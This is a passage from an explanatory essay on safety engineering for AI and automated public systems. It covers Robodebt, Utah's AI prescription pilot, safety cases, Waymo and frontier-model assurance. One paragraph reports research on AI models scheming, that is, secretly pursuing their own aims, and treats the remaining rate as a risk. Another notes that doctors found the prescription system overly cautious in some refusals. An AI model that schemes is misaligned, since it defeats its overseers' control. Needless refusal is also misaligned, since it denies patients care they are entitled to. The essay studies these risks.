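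The harm is also spread across many people. Each Robodebt recipient got a separate letter and had no way to see that thousands of others had the same problem. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's finding that the scheme made many people "feel like criminals". People who feel that way are probably less likely to compare letters with their neighbours.

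The people an institution harms are usually its main means of detecting errors. Michigan's auditors found that the state's unemployment agency needed to explain better to people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds adds that the inadequate notices kept people from appealing in time. A bad notice is a common-cause failure because it removes both the accused person's protection and the agency's means of discovering the error.

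If half the people wrongly accused receive a notice they can understand, and a fifth of those appeal and win, the agency hears about only one error in ten.

Many institutional decisions also lack a neutral safe state. Waiting to collect a disputed debt is close to neutral, because it costs the government little. But stopping someone's weekly benefit while officials check a doubtful claim can leave them unable to pay the rent, and continuing to pay may leave them with a debt. An office usually has to choose the error it can repair more easily, and recovering an overpayment is normally easier than undoing the harm of missed rent.

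### Notice, suspension, sampling and caps

**Notice before effect** gives the person time to object while the decision is still easy to stop. To work as a safeguard, the notice has to arrive, state the facts and the calculation, and explain how to object. If nobody replies, the office has to treat the silence as missing data and should try another address or another source before it acts.

**Suspending a decision during appeal** keeps it from doing harm before someone independent has examined it. The drawback is that people could appeal just to delay payment. The cost is modest for debts and higher for continuing benefits, but since 1970 the US Supreme Court has required a hearing before welfare payments stop, so a benefits system can evidently run this way.

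**Sampling** is the safeguard that would most clearly have exposed MiDAS. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that five randomly chosen findings are all correct is 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. One official checking five files by telephone could have found the problem in the first week. Rarer errors need larger samples. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision. An office should also take separate samples from groups that might suffer particular errors, such as students, because a sample of 300 may include only a handful of them.

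Reviewers need evidence other than what the system used. A clerk who checked Robodebt's arithmetic against the same annual tax figure the system used would have found it correct nearly every time.

**Caps on volume** limit how many decisions take effect before the sample results come back. MiDAS flagged roughly 2,400 cases a month. With a cap of 100 and the same 93% error rate, the first month would have produced 93 false accusations instead of more than 2,200. But a cap only slows the harm unless someone checks those first 100 cases.

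The four safeguards are less independent than they look, because suspension depends on an appeal, which depends on the notice. Only sampling can detect errors without any action by the person harmed, so an analyst should be reluctant to rely on the other three without sampling.

### Are these harms accidents?

In the PHASE guideline, which adapts STPA for AI, Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the disregard or violation of a stakeholder's value, so that the term covers more than death and damage. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about many social harms, so the guideline treats all potential types of harm as valid. This prevents an analyst from dismissing an inconvenient harm at the start, but it also produces a longer list that someone still has to rank.

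Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in 2022 for applying the lessons of system safety to AI. He argued that a model is one component in a larger arrangement of people, rules and institutions, and that safety is a property of the whole arrangement. Robodebt fits this well, because the same arithmetic could have been harmless if used only to choose which files a clerk should check.

In a separate 2023 study, Rismani and other researchers interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners in industry about using FMEA and STPA for social and ethical risks. The practitioners thought these could provide a useful structure, but the study also found that the methods would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The PHASE paper adds that people in the same company often identify and reduce harms separately, which makes it hard to draw a control structure that crosses team boundaries. These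 findings are about whether people would use the methods, so they don't show that using them reduces social harm.

A deeper objection is that harms like Robodebt are political choices, so treating them as accidents is naive or even an excuse. The Royal Commission wrote that there are "different mindsets one can adopt in relation to social welfare policy" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). One recognises that many citizens need income support at some time, and the other treats recipients mainly as a cost. A government with the second mindset might read a list of hazards and proceed anyway. Robodebt's officials received legal warnings more specific than most hazard analyses, and the scheme still ran for years.

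However, few governments intend everything that results from their decisions. Australia's government had a legitimate aim, to recover overpayments, but it ended up repaying money and missing its own financial goals. Michigan's politicians had no reason to want a faulty data import. A hazard analysis would also have forced somebody to either include "a person pays a debt they don't owe" in a written list of losses or leave it out, which would have made the choice easier to challenge.

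This reply seems fully convincing for MiDAS's data fault but only partly convincing for Robodebt. STPA can include ministers as controllers, but it doesn't let an analyst overrule them. When those in power accept a loss that falls on other people, protection has to come from courts, voters and journalists. Safety engineering can give them evidence, and it can also reduce the many harms that nobody intended.

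### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025 that allows its AI system to renew prescriptions. The state waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

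The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the system renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system queries Surescripts, a service that records dispensed prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances, and can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

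| Phase | Patients | Doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement therefore includes sampling, a cap on volume and a way for patients to request a human reviewer, which is much better protection than people in Michigan had. From phase two, a renewal would reach the pharmacy without a doctor's decision. Pharmacists would see that it came from an AI system and could refer it to a doctor, so they might still catch some errors, such as a wrong dose. But they usually wouldn't have the patient's recent blood tests.

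Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. It describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, which is weaker than the full review in the agreement. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate in 97%. Doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

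These figures are encouraging, but the doctors judged the renewals from the information the AI system had gathered. Suppose a hospital tells a patient to stop taking a blood-pressure drug because her kidneys are failing. She leaves confused about which pills to stop, and the old prescription still appears active in Surescripts. The AI system asks whether anything has changed, and she says no. The system recommends renewal, and a careful doctor who reads the conversation agrees. Both lack the hospital record, so their agreement is little evidence that the renewal is safe. The American College of Physicians says more generally that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently. State of Utah slides report that reviewers agree with the AI system as often as they agree with each other, but the same objection applies to that comparison.

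Utah's AI office examined this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It acknowledged that a full health record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline. The office argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records, and that a strict requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, perhaps 22% of Utah adults.

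The office's argument about access is reasonable, but its argument that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which recent tests matter most is weaker. The same memorandum names metformin and statins as drugs for which laboratory results are relevant, and both are on the list. It also proposes blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone and the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had passed the original expert review. The state slides confirm that one drug has since come off the list.

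Refusing a renewal isn't necessarily a safe state either, because patients can be harmed by going without their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and renewals are only part of that. For many drugs, a workable safe state would be a short supply and a prompt appointment. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days in some circumstances without the prescriber's approval. A short supply wouldn't suit a patient on a blood thinner who reports unusual bruising, and the memorandum proposes referring such a patient to a doctor.

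The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors approved every renewal in that period, so the record is evidence about the doctors and the AI system together. Patients are also poor at detecting harm from renewals. Someone whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the decline with a renewal.

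The later phases are too small to settle the question. If phases one and two produce no harmful renewal among 1,250 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of harm of about 1 in 400 patients. A service with 100,000 patients could harm about 240 of them without exceeding that bound. In phase three, a 5–10% sample would miss any particular dangerous renewal at least 90% of the time. Sampling can reveal a common error, but it doesn't protect patients whose cases nobody reads.

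Some of the feedback paths have improved since the launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for the pilot to be suspended. State officials refused, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but they have since formed a joint working group with the board. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reported no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has now started one. The AI office also proposed removing Doctronic's statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". This is partly a safety measure, because a company that pays for its errors has more reason to look for them.

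*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually run without human review. In one, Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or oral drugs. Its operating domain is more cautious than Doctronic's, even though a first prescription sounds riskier than a renewal.

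Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft state law from November 2026 would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. This definition would rule out batch signatures like Cigna's, but it would not by itself give the reviewer the missing hospital record.

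Before Doctronic moves to phase two, the independent evaluators could take 300 patients whose full records are available and have doctors decide on each renewal from those records, without seeing the AI system's answer. If the system approved no renewal that these doctors considered dangerous, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the rate of such approvals was below 1% for similar patients. Patients without a regular doctor, whom the pilot most hopes to reach, might differ, so the study would also need to include some of them and give them blood tests and an appointment.

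## What is a safety case, and does it make systems safer?

Before the water plant's AI system doses a real town's water, somebody has to decide whether the hazard tables, fault tree, test records and separate sensors are enough. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence behind that decision. The definition in UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition and describes how Waymo writes its own case.

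A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument. Suppose the plant's outlet valve closed in all 300 of its tests. The engineers still have to explain why these results show that the town is protected. They may have tested the valve in clean water at low flow, while the town needs it to close against dirty water at full flow.

### From reactors to oil platforms

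*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in British nuclear regulation to 1965. They spread after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations followed in 1992.

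Safety cases shifted the work of analysing hazards from the regulator to the operator. Under prescriptive rules, a regulator might specify the thickness of a firewall, and an inspector would check that the wall was there. An operator who must make a safety case has to work out what could start a fire on its own platform and argue that the protection is good enough. The regulator then looks for flaws in the argument.

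### How engineers draw the argument

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It has four main elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim that is either true or false, such as "the outlet valve closes when the chlorine is low".
- A strategy, drawn as a slanted box, explains how a claim divides into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard.
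- A solution, drawn as a circle, points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context, drawn as a box with rounded ends, fixes what the words in a claim mean and where the claim applies.

The engineers keep dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly. A rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, works in much the same way.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and three context boxes specify what it means. One names the pump's design document, and another refers to the user's guide to define routine use. The third defines "adequately safe" as reducing every risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable, a British legal test under which a company may stop reducing a risk only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.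 The strategy is to address the known hazards in turn: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

The context boxes limit the claim a great deal. If a patient uses the pump in a way the guide doesn't describe, the case gives no reason to believe the pump is safe.

Hawkins also recommends separating the risk argument from the confidence argument. "The valve closes when the chlorine is low" belongs in the risk argument, because a closed valve protects people. "Qualified engineers tested the valve" is a reason to trust the test report but doesn't itself protect anyone, so it belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins warns that mixing the two often produces a long, rambling argument in which readers struggle to find the part about risk.

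### A case for the chlorine plant

The plant's top claim could be "With the AI system setting the dose, the plant is acceptably safe for supplying the town from this river". The context would identify the model version and list the equipment, including the separate sensor for the outlet valve. It would also describe the operating domain and define "acceptably safe" through three targets. The targets are invented for this example. A real water company would have to agree on them with the health authorities, and the townspeople should have a say too.

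The strategy is to argue over each of the plant's three hazards.

| Sub-claim | Calculated frequency | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water with too little chlorine enters the mains less than once in 100 years | Once in 174 years | The fault tree, 300 valve tests without a failure, and 3,000 days of river records on which the model made no error |
| Water with too much chlorine enters the mains less than once in 1,000 years | Once in 5,000 years | The layer-of-protection analysis, with tests of the pump's hard limit and the chlorine trip |
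| A closed valve leaves the town without water less than once in 25 years | Once in 37 years | The event tree, reservoir records, and timed drills for restoring the supply |

The first two frequencies come from the earlier calculations for a plant with separate sensors. The third is based on the assumptions that a low dose closes the valve about once every 22 months and that the stored water runs out in one closure out of 20. It leaves out closures caused by false readings, so the true interval is shorter than 37 years, but nobody has worked out by how much. In GSN, a small diamond under a claim marks an unfinished branch, and the engineers should draw one here.

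### Two defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. Hawkins calls defeaters challenges and distinguishes those that rebut a claim, by giving reasons to think it is false, from those that undercut it, by showing that the evidence doesn't support it.

Suppose a maintenance worker points out that one technician calibrates both outlet sensors with the same bottle of reference solution. If the solution is wrong, both sensors read too high. If one sensor error in ten affects both, weak water reaches the town about once every 42 years. This rebuts the first sub-claim, that it would happen less than once in 100 years.

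Hawkins lists five possible responses: show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give further grounds for confidence, commit the operators to some practice, or monitor for signs of the problem. The plant's engineers could change the system by buying a second sensor of a different make and having another technician calibrate it on a different day with a different solution. According to the fault tree, they would meet the target if no more than 2% of sensor errors still affected both sensors. At 2%, the calculated rate is once in 107 years.

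However, the engineers can't measure that 2%. By the rule of three, they would need to see about 150 sensor errors with none shared by both sensors, and two sensors that each err once in 2,000 days would take about 400 years to produce that many. The engineers would have to rely on records from many similar plants and on reasoning about what the two sensors still have in common. If a reviewer found this unconvincing, the engineers could add a second, independent outlet valve behind the first. The plant would then meet the target even if 5% of sensor errors affected both sensors.

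The second defeater undercuts the claim about the model, because the 3,000 days of records come from another river, which never carries ash. If ash reached the plant on one day in 200 and the model underdosed the water every time, weak water would enter the mains about once every 35 years, even with the improved sensors and one valve. The town would run out of water about once every eight or nine years. In practice, ash would arrive for days in a row, so the stored water could easily run out in the first bad fire season.

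A better answer to that problem is to narrow the operating domain, because a second valve wouldn't help. The AI system would set the dose only while the water absorbed no more ultraviolet light than it did in the training records. Above that level, the operators would take over and use a higher dose they had already tried in the laboratory on river water mixed with ash.

This answer adds three claims to the case: that the ultraviolet sensor detects ash early enough, that the higher dose works, and that somebody is there to take over at three in the morning. The engineers can test the first two before any fire. They can support the third only with duty rosters and drill results, which they must keep collecting for as long as the plant runs.

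### Four methods for AI

Traditional safety case methods offer little guidance on choosing training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) addressed this gap. It divides work on a learned component into six stages: defining its role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the larger system. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in an argument template.

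According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always states safety requirements in terms of the model's performance and robustness, and it covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples. At the plant, "keep at least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the outlet" might become "set a dose within 0.3 milligrams of the right one for every kind of water in the operating domain". The developers would then have to show that the training data include every kind of water in that domain. This should reveal that ash is missing from the data, but only if somebody thought of ash when describing the domain.

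*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a model that detects pedestrians for an automatic emergency brake. The process calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The brake was a demonstrator that ran in a simulator, so the example shows more about how much work a full case takes than about whether that work protects pedestrians.

AMLAS assumes that someone has already decided what the whole system needs from its model. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a companion method from York, covers this earlier step. Engineers describe the environment and the decisions the system will make in it, look for hazardous scenarios, and plan what the system should do if it ends up outside its operating domain. The plan to hand control of the dose to the operators when the river changes belongs in this step, because improving the model would not supply it.

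UL 4600 is a standard for judging whether a finished case is complete enough. It lists many topics, from sensor faults to maintenance, and developers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark and requires no particular test, but it calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim while the system is in use. The plant could count the days when ultraviolet absorption exceeds the limit. If the case assumes two such days a year and the operators count five in May, they know the assumption is wrong before anyone falls ill.

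The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in 2025, puts these technical claims under wider ethical ones. Developers have to argue that the system brings a benefit, avoids unjustified harm, respects people's autonomy, and shares its benefits and risks fairly. SACE and AMLAS supply most of the support for the claim about harm. Fairness matters when the town's stored water runs low, for example, because homes on the highest ground lose pressure first. A target of one dry spell in 25 years applies to the town as a whole, but the BIG argument would also require somebody to justify why the same streets run dry every time.

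Some difficulties remain with all four. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems have no right answers to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Often nobody certified those people or that software either. A benefits agency could have made this argument for an AI system that was no worse than MiDAS. Lee and colleagues also note that many organisations build on a model owned by another company, which may update it without telling them. A plant that relied on such a model for dosing couldn't be sure that its safety case still described the model setting the dose.

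### What Waymo has published

Waymo has the best-documented safety case for a driverless service, although nobody outside the company and its regulators can read the case itself. Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe their 2023 publication as "a methods paper, not a results paper". The safety case's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that claim, Waymo separates hazards in the vehicle's equipment, in the way it drives, and in running the service, such as poor maintenance. It writes the claims in ordinary language in tables instead of drawing them in GSN.

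Waymo went further in 2025. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases new software. Four of them give an idea of the range:

- In simulated conflicts that other road users start, Waymo compares its software with a reference model of driver behaviour. Internally it uses a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger.
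- It predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with an adjusted human rate.
- It predicts how often cars will stop where they shouldn't or become stranded, with particular attention to places near fast roads.
- It examines scenarios that could cause severe injuries, including how quickly its staff are still discovering new ones.

The last criterion is a sensible way to estimate how many dangerous scenarios the analysts have missed. If they still find a new one every week, many more probably remain.

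The paper doesn't give the targets, so readers know that Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver, but not how far the software may fall short before the company holds back a release. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum standards. They also say that such different risks can't currently be combined into a fully quantitative total, so people at Waymo have to weigh the results for the twelve criteria against each other.

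Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they follow these policies. They concluded that the programme meets ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and an industry guide to assessing safety cases. In a separate audit of the staff who advise cars remotely, the auditors spent several days watching them work.

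This is good evidence that Waymo has a serious process and uses it. An auditor can confirm this without judging whether the cars are safe enough, and nothing in the announcement indicates that TÜV SÜD tried to judge that. The announcement also doesn't mention any weaknesses the auditors found.

Companies usually give the full safety case to regulators but not to the public, because it contains commercially sensitive details. This secrecy matters less in cities where Waymo already operates, since outsiders can examine the crash record there. But Waymo has to decide whether to start driving in snow before it has a crash record in those conditions, so the public has to trust a safety case it can't read.

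### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic extinguisher and that the crew couldn't get to. All 14 people on board died, about 18 months after the Nimrod's safety case was completed.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, harshly criticised the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books, the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Yet fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s should have worried them.

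In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturers to write it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or had no proper remedy.

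The review concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with "proper skill, care and attention". This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible because fuel next to a pipe at 400 degrees is not an obscure hazard.

Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors, along with the design of the pipes, the history of leaks, the age of the aircraft and budget cuts. The safety case did not cause the fire, since the aircraft would have had the same pipe and the same leaks without one. But it reassured people who might otherwise have looked more closely, and it used up money and four years of attention. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence that a bad safety case can be worse than none, but little evidence of what a good one achieves.

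Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in the speech. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

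One of Haddon-Cave's dozen general criticisms is that auditors tend to examine the process and not the substance. Waymo's description of its TÜV SÜD audit closely fits this criticism. However, Waymo's own staff wrote its safety case, which avoids the outsourcing that Haddon-Cave considered very harmful.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem lies in the approach and not only in careless work. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument are prone to confirmation bias. They look for evidence that supports the conclusion and tend to overlook the rest. The plant's engineers will think of the 3,000 clean days if a manager asks them to show that the model is reliable, but they may start to wonder which rivers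 are missing from the records if asked how the model could poison the town.

Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The most common reply is that someone independent should challenge the argument. Wilkinson, in a review also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, says that the British and Australian offshore regulators emphasize rigorous challenge for this reason, and that Leveson's paper pays too little attention to those regulators. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime and was the main designer of the Australian regulator, so he knows both well but is hardly neutral.

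A post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, which appears to be by Leveson, objects that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise. This seems right about reviewers who only read the finished document. The plant's safety case contains a neat fault tree and a record of 3,000 clean days, but doesn't mention ash. As with a hazard list drafted by a language model, reviewers should do better if they write their own list before reading the case, and if they have the time and money to run a few tests.

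The post argues for prescriptive rules based on past experience. Leveson's paper cites the American nuclear submarine fleet as a success, but Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs those submarines and they come in only a few designs, whereas almost every oil platform is different. AI systems vary even more, and most have too short a history to base rules on. Regulators can combine such rules with safety cases, as Lord Cullen recommended after Piper Alpha. A rule could require every water plant to have an outlet sensor that its dosing system doesn't use, since sharing a sensor is a bad idea whichever model the plant uses. The safety case could then concentrate on the model, for which nobody yet knows the right rules.

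Another reply is to make the authors look for defeaters themselves. Hawkins proposes a method that requires them to do this every time they divide a claim, and to record the defeaters they have answered so that a reader can see what they considered. For the insulin pump, they find five challenges. The most valuable is that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the log, so the authors add a fourth claim to cover it.

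The example also shows the method's limits. The allergy was identified because somebody knew about the earlier pumps, but there may be nobody with such knowledge of a new kind of AI system. The developers also judge their own answers. They dismiss the possibility that users might modify the pump because they see no credible way to do it, and they cite their own tests. They may be right, but biased developers would write the same thing. Hawkins illustrates the method only on this simplified pump and does not compare it with ordinary practice, so we don't know how much bias it removes.

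The third reply is that a safety case has to be maintained. Leveson and Haddon-Cave both describe cases that people write once and then leave unused. If the plant's case depends on different technicians calibrating the two sensors, somebody has to check the calibration log every month. If the second technician falls ill in June and the first calibrates both sensors, the claim becomes false that day, even though the document hasn't changed and nothing has gone wrong. An incident can require a much larger revision. This is the most convincing of the three replies for AI systems, because their models and surroundings change often, but maintenance also makes a safety case a permanent expense.

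### Do safety cases work?

These replies explain how a safety case could make a system safer, but there is little evidence that safety cases do so. Habli and colleagues, who have spent much of their careers developing the method, call the evidence for its value "poor". The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews. Practitioners were mostly positive, but engineers who have spent months on a safety case may be biased when judging whether it was worth the effort.

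Wilkinson quotes a review that the British regulator commissioned of its own regime in 2003. The review found "good support" for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review examined perceived benefits, so its findings also depend largely on what people in the industry believed.

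The evidence against safety cases is no better. Wilkinson quotes Leveson as saying that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", but objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea data don't support the claim. Even a correct comparison would be weak evidence, because governments tend to require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous.

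Major disasters are too rare for accident records to show whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose a group of oil platforms averaged one major disaster every 20 years before safety cases. By the rule of three, it would take 60 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Even if safety cases halved the rate, the chance of 60 years without a disaster would be only 22%. The equipment, the companies and the price of oil would also have changed over that time, so safety cases might not be the reason for a lower rate.

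Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a case deserves. If the plant's top claim depends on ten others, and the engineers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent. The claims are unlikely to be independent, though, and the 95% is itself a guess. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, without testing the method through experiments or past cases.

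Habli and colleagues argue that the useful question is whether a safety case is a better use of money and effort than other safety work. To answer it, researchers could give 20 teams the same plant design with ten hidden flaws. Half the teams would write a safety case, and the others would spend the same number of hours on further hazard analysis and testing. If the teams that wrote safety cases found and fixed more flaws, that would be stronger evidence for safety cases than anyone has now, though it would not prove that they prevent accidents.

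Until somebody does this, the most defensible view is that a safety case probably helps when people who know the system write it early enough to change the design. At that stage, asking "who calibrates the sensors?" can still lead to a different purchase. A safety case probably does little good, and may do harm, when consultants write it afterwards to satisfy a requirement. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe similar criticism that poor practice had encouraged a "tick-box" approach to safety and contributed to accidents.

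### Arguing from tests at release

Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have adopted the idea of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, is one of the papers that introduced this use. It acknowledges the lack of empirical evidence for their effectiveness and, like Habli and colleagues, cites practitioners' favorable opinion of them.

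Feakins and colleagues at York think that this new literature uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In their view, its typical argument is that a model is safe to release because the developer has tested it and found nothing dangerous. They compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only part of the argument. A safety case should therefore cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to retirement.

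They also argue that papers on frontier AI justify safety cases by their use in the nuclear industry and aviation. If the version for frontier AI leaves out what those industries do, those industries' experience is no longer a reason to adopt it.

This second point is weaker than it looks, because Habli, one of the three authors, had earlier found that hardly anyone has shown safety cases to work in those industries either. Departing from their practice therefore isn't necessarily a loss. But the criticism of release tests doesn't depend on what those industries do. To find the weakness in the plant's model, somebody had to look at the earlier decision about which rivers to collect data from.

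For a frontier model, the comparable decisions include whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and whether to choose a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes such decisions. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events beneath it: deceptive behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

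Their evidence comes from published research on various models, so the sketch is no closer to a real case than the ones they criticise. They discuss how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, used a training method to cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But a model that met a million similar situations could still scheme in nearly 10,000 of them, so the developer would also have to argue about how often such situations arise and what stops the model when they do.

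A more basic difficulty is that AI developers understand the effects of their decisions less well than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can predict fairly accurately how a different alloy will affect a turbine blade, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for an engine, and tests have to support more of the argument. Each kind of evidence covers some of what the other misses, which is a reason to combine them.

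Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk, as long as the work begins early. OpenAI now writes safety cases for training as well as for release. Starting early also makes it easier to act on the findings. At the water plant, adding records from a burnt valley before training might take a few emails to another water company. Adding them after launch would mean retraining the model and repeating the tests while the old version kept dosing the town's water.

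## How do incidents get back into the analysis?

An incident can show analysts where their hazard analysis was wrong, but somebody has to notice it and report it to people who can act. Those people then have to work out why it happened, change the hazard analysis as well as the system, and test whether the change worked. Waymo's trouble with school buses is one of the best-documented examples involving AI. The company finished installing a fix 56 days after the first known event, and a year later a regulator was still asking whether the fix had been adequate.

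### From a television report to a recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

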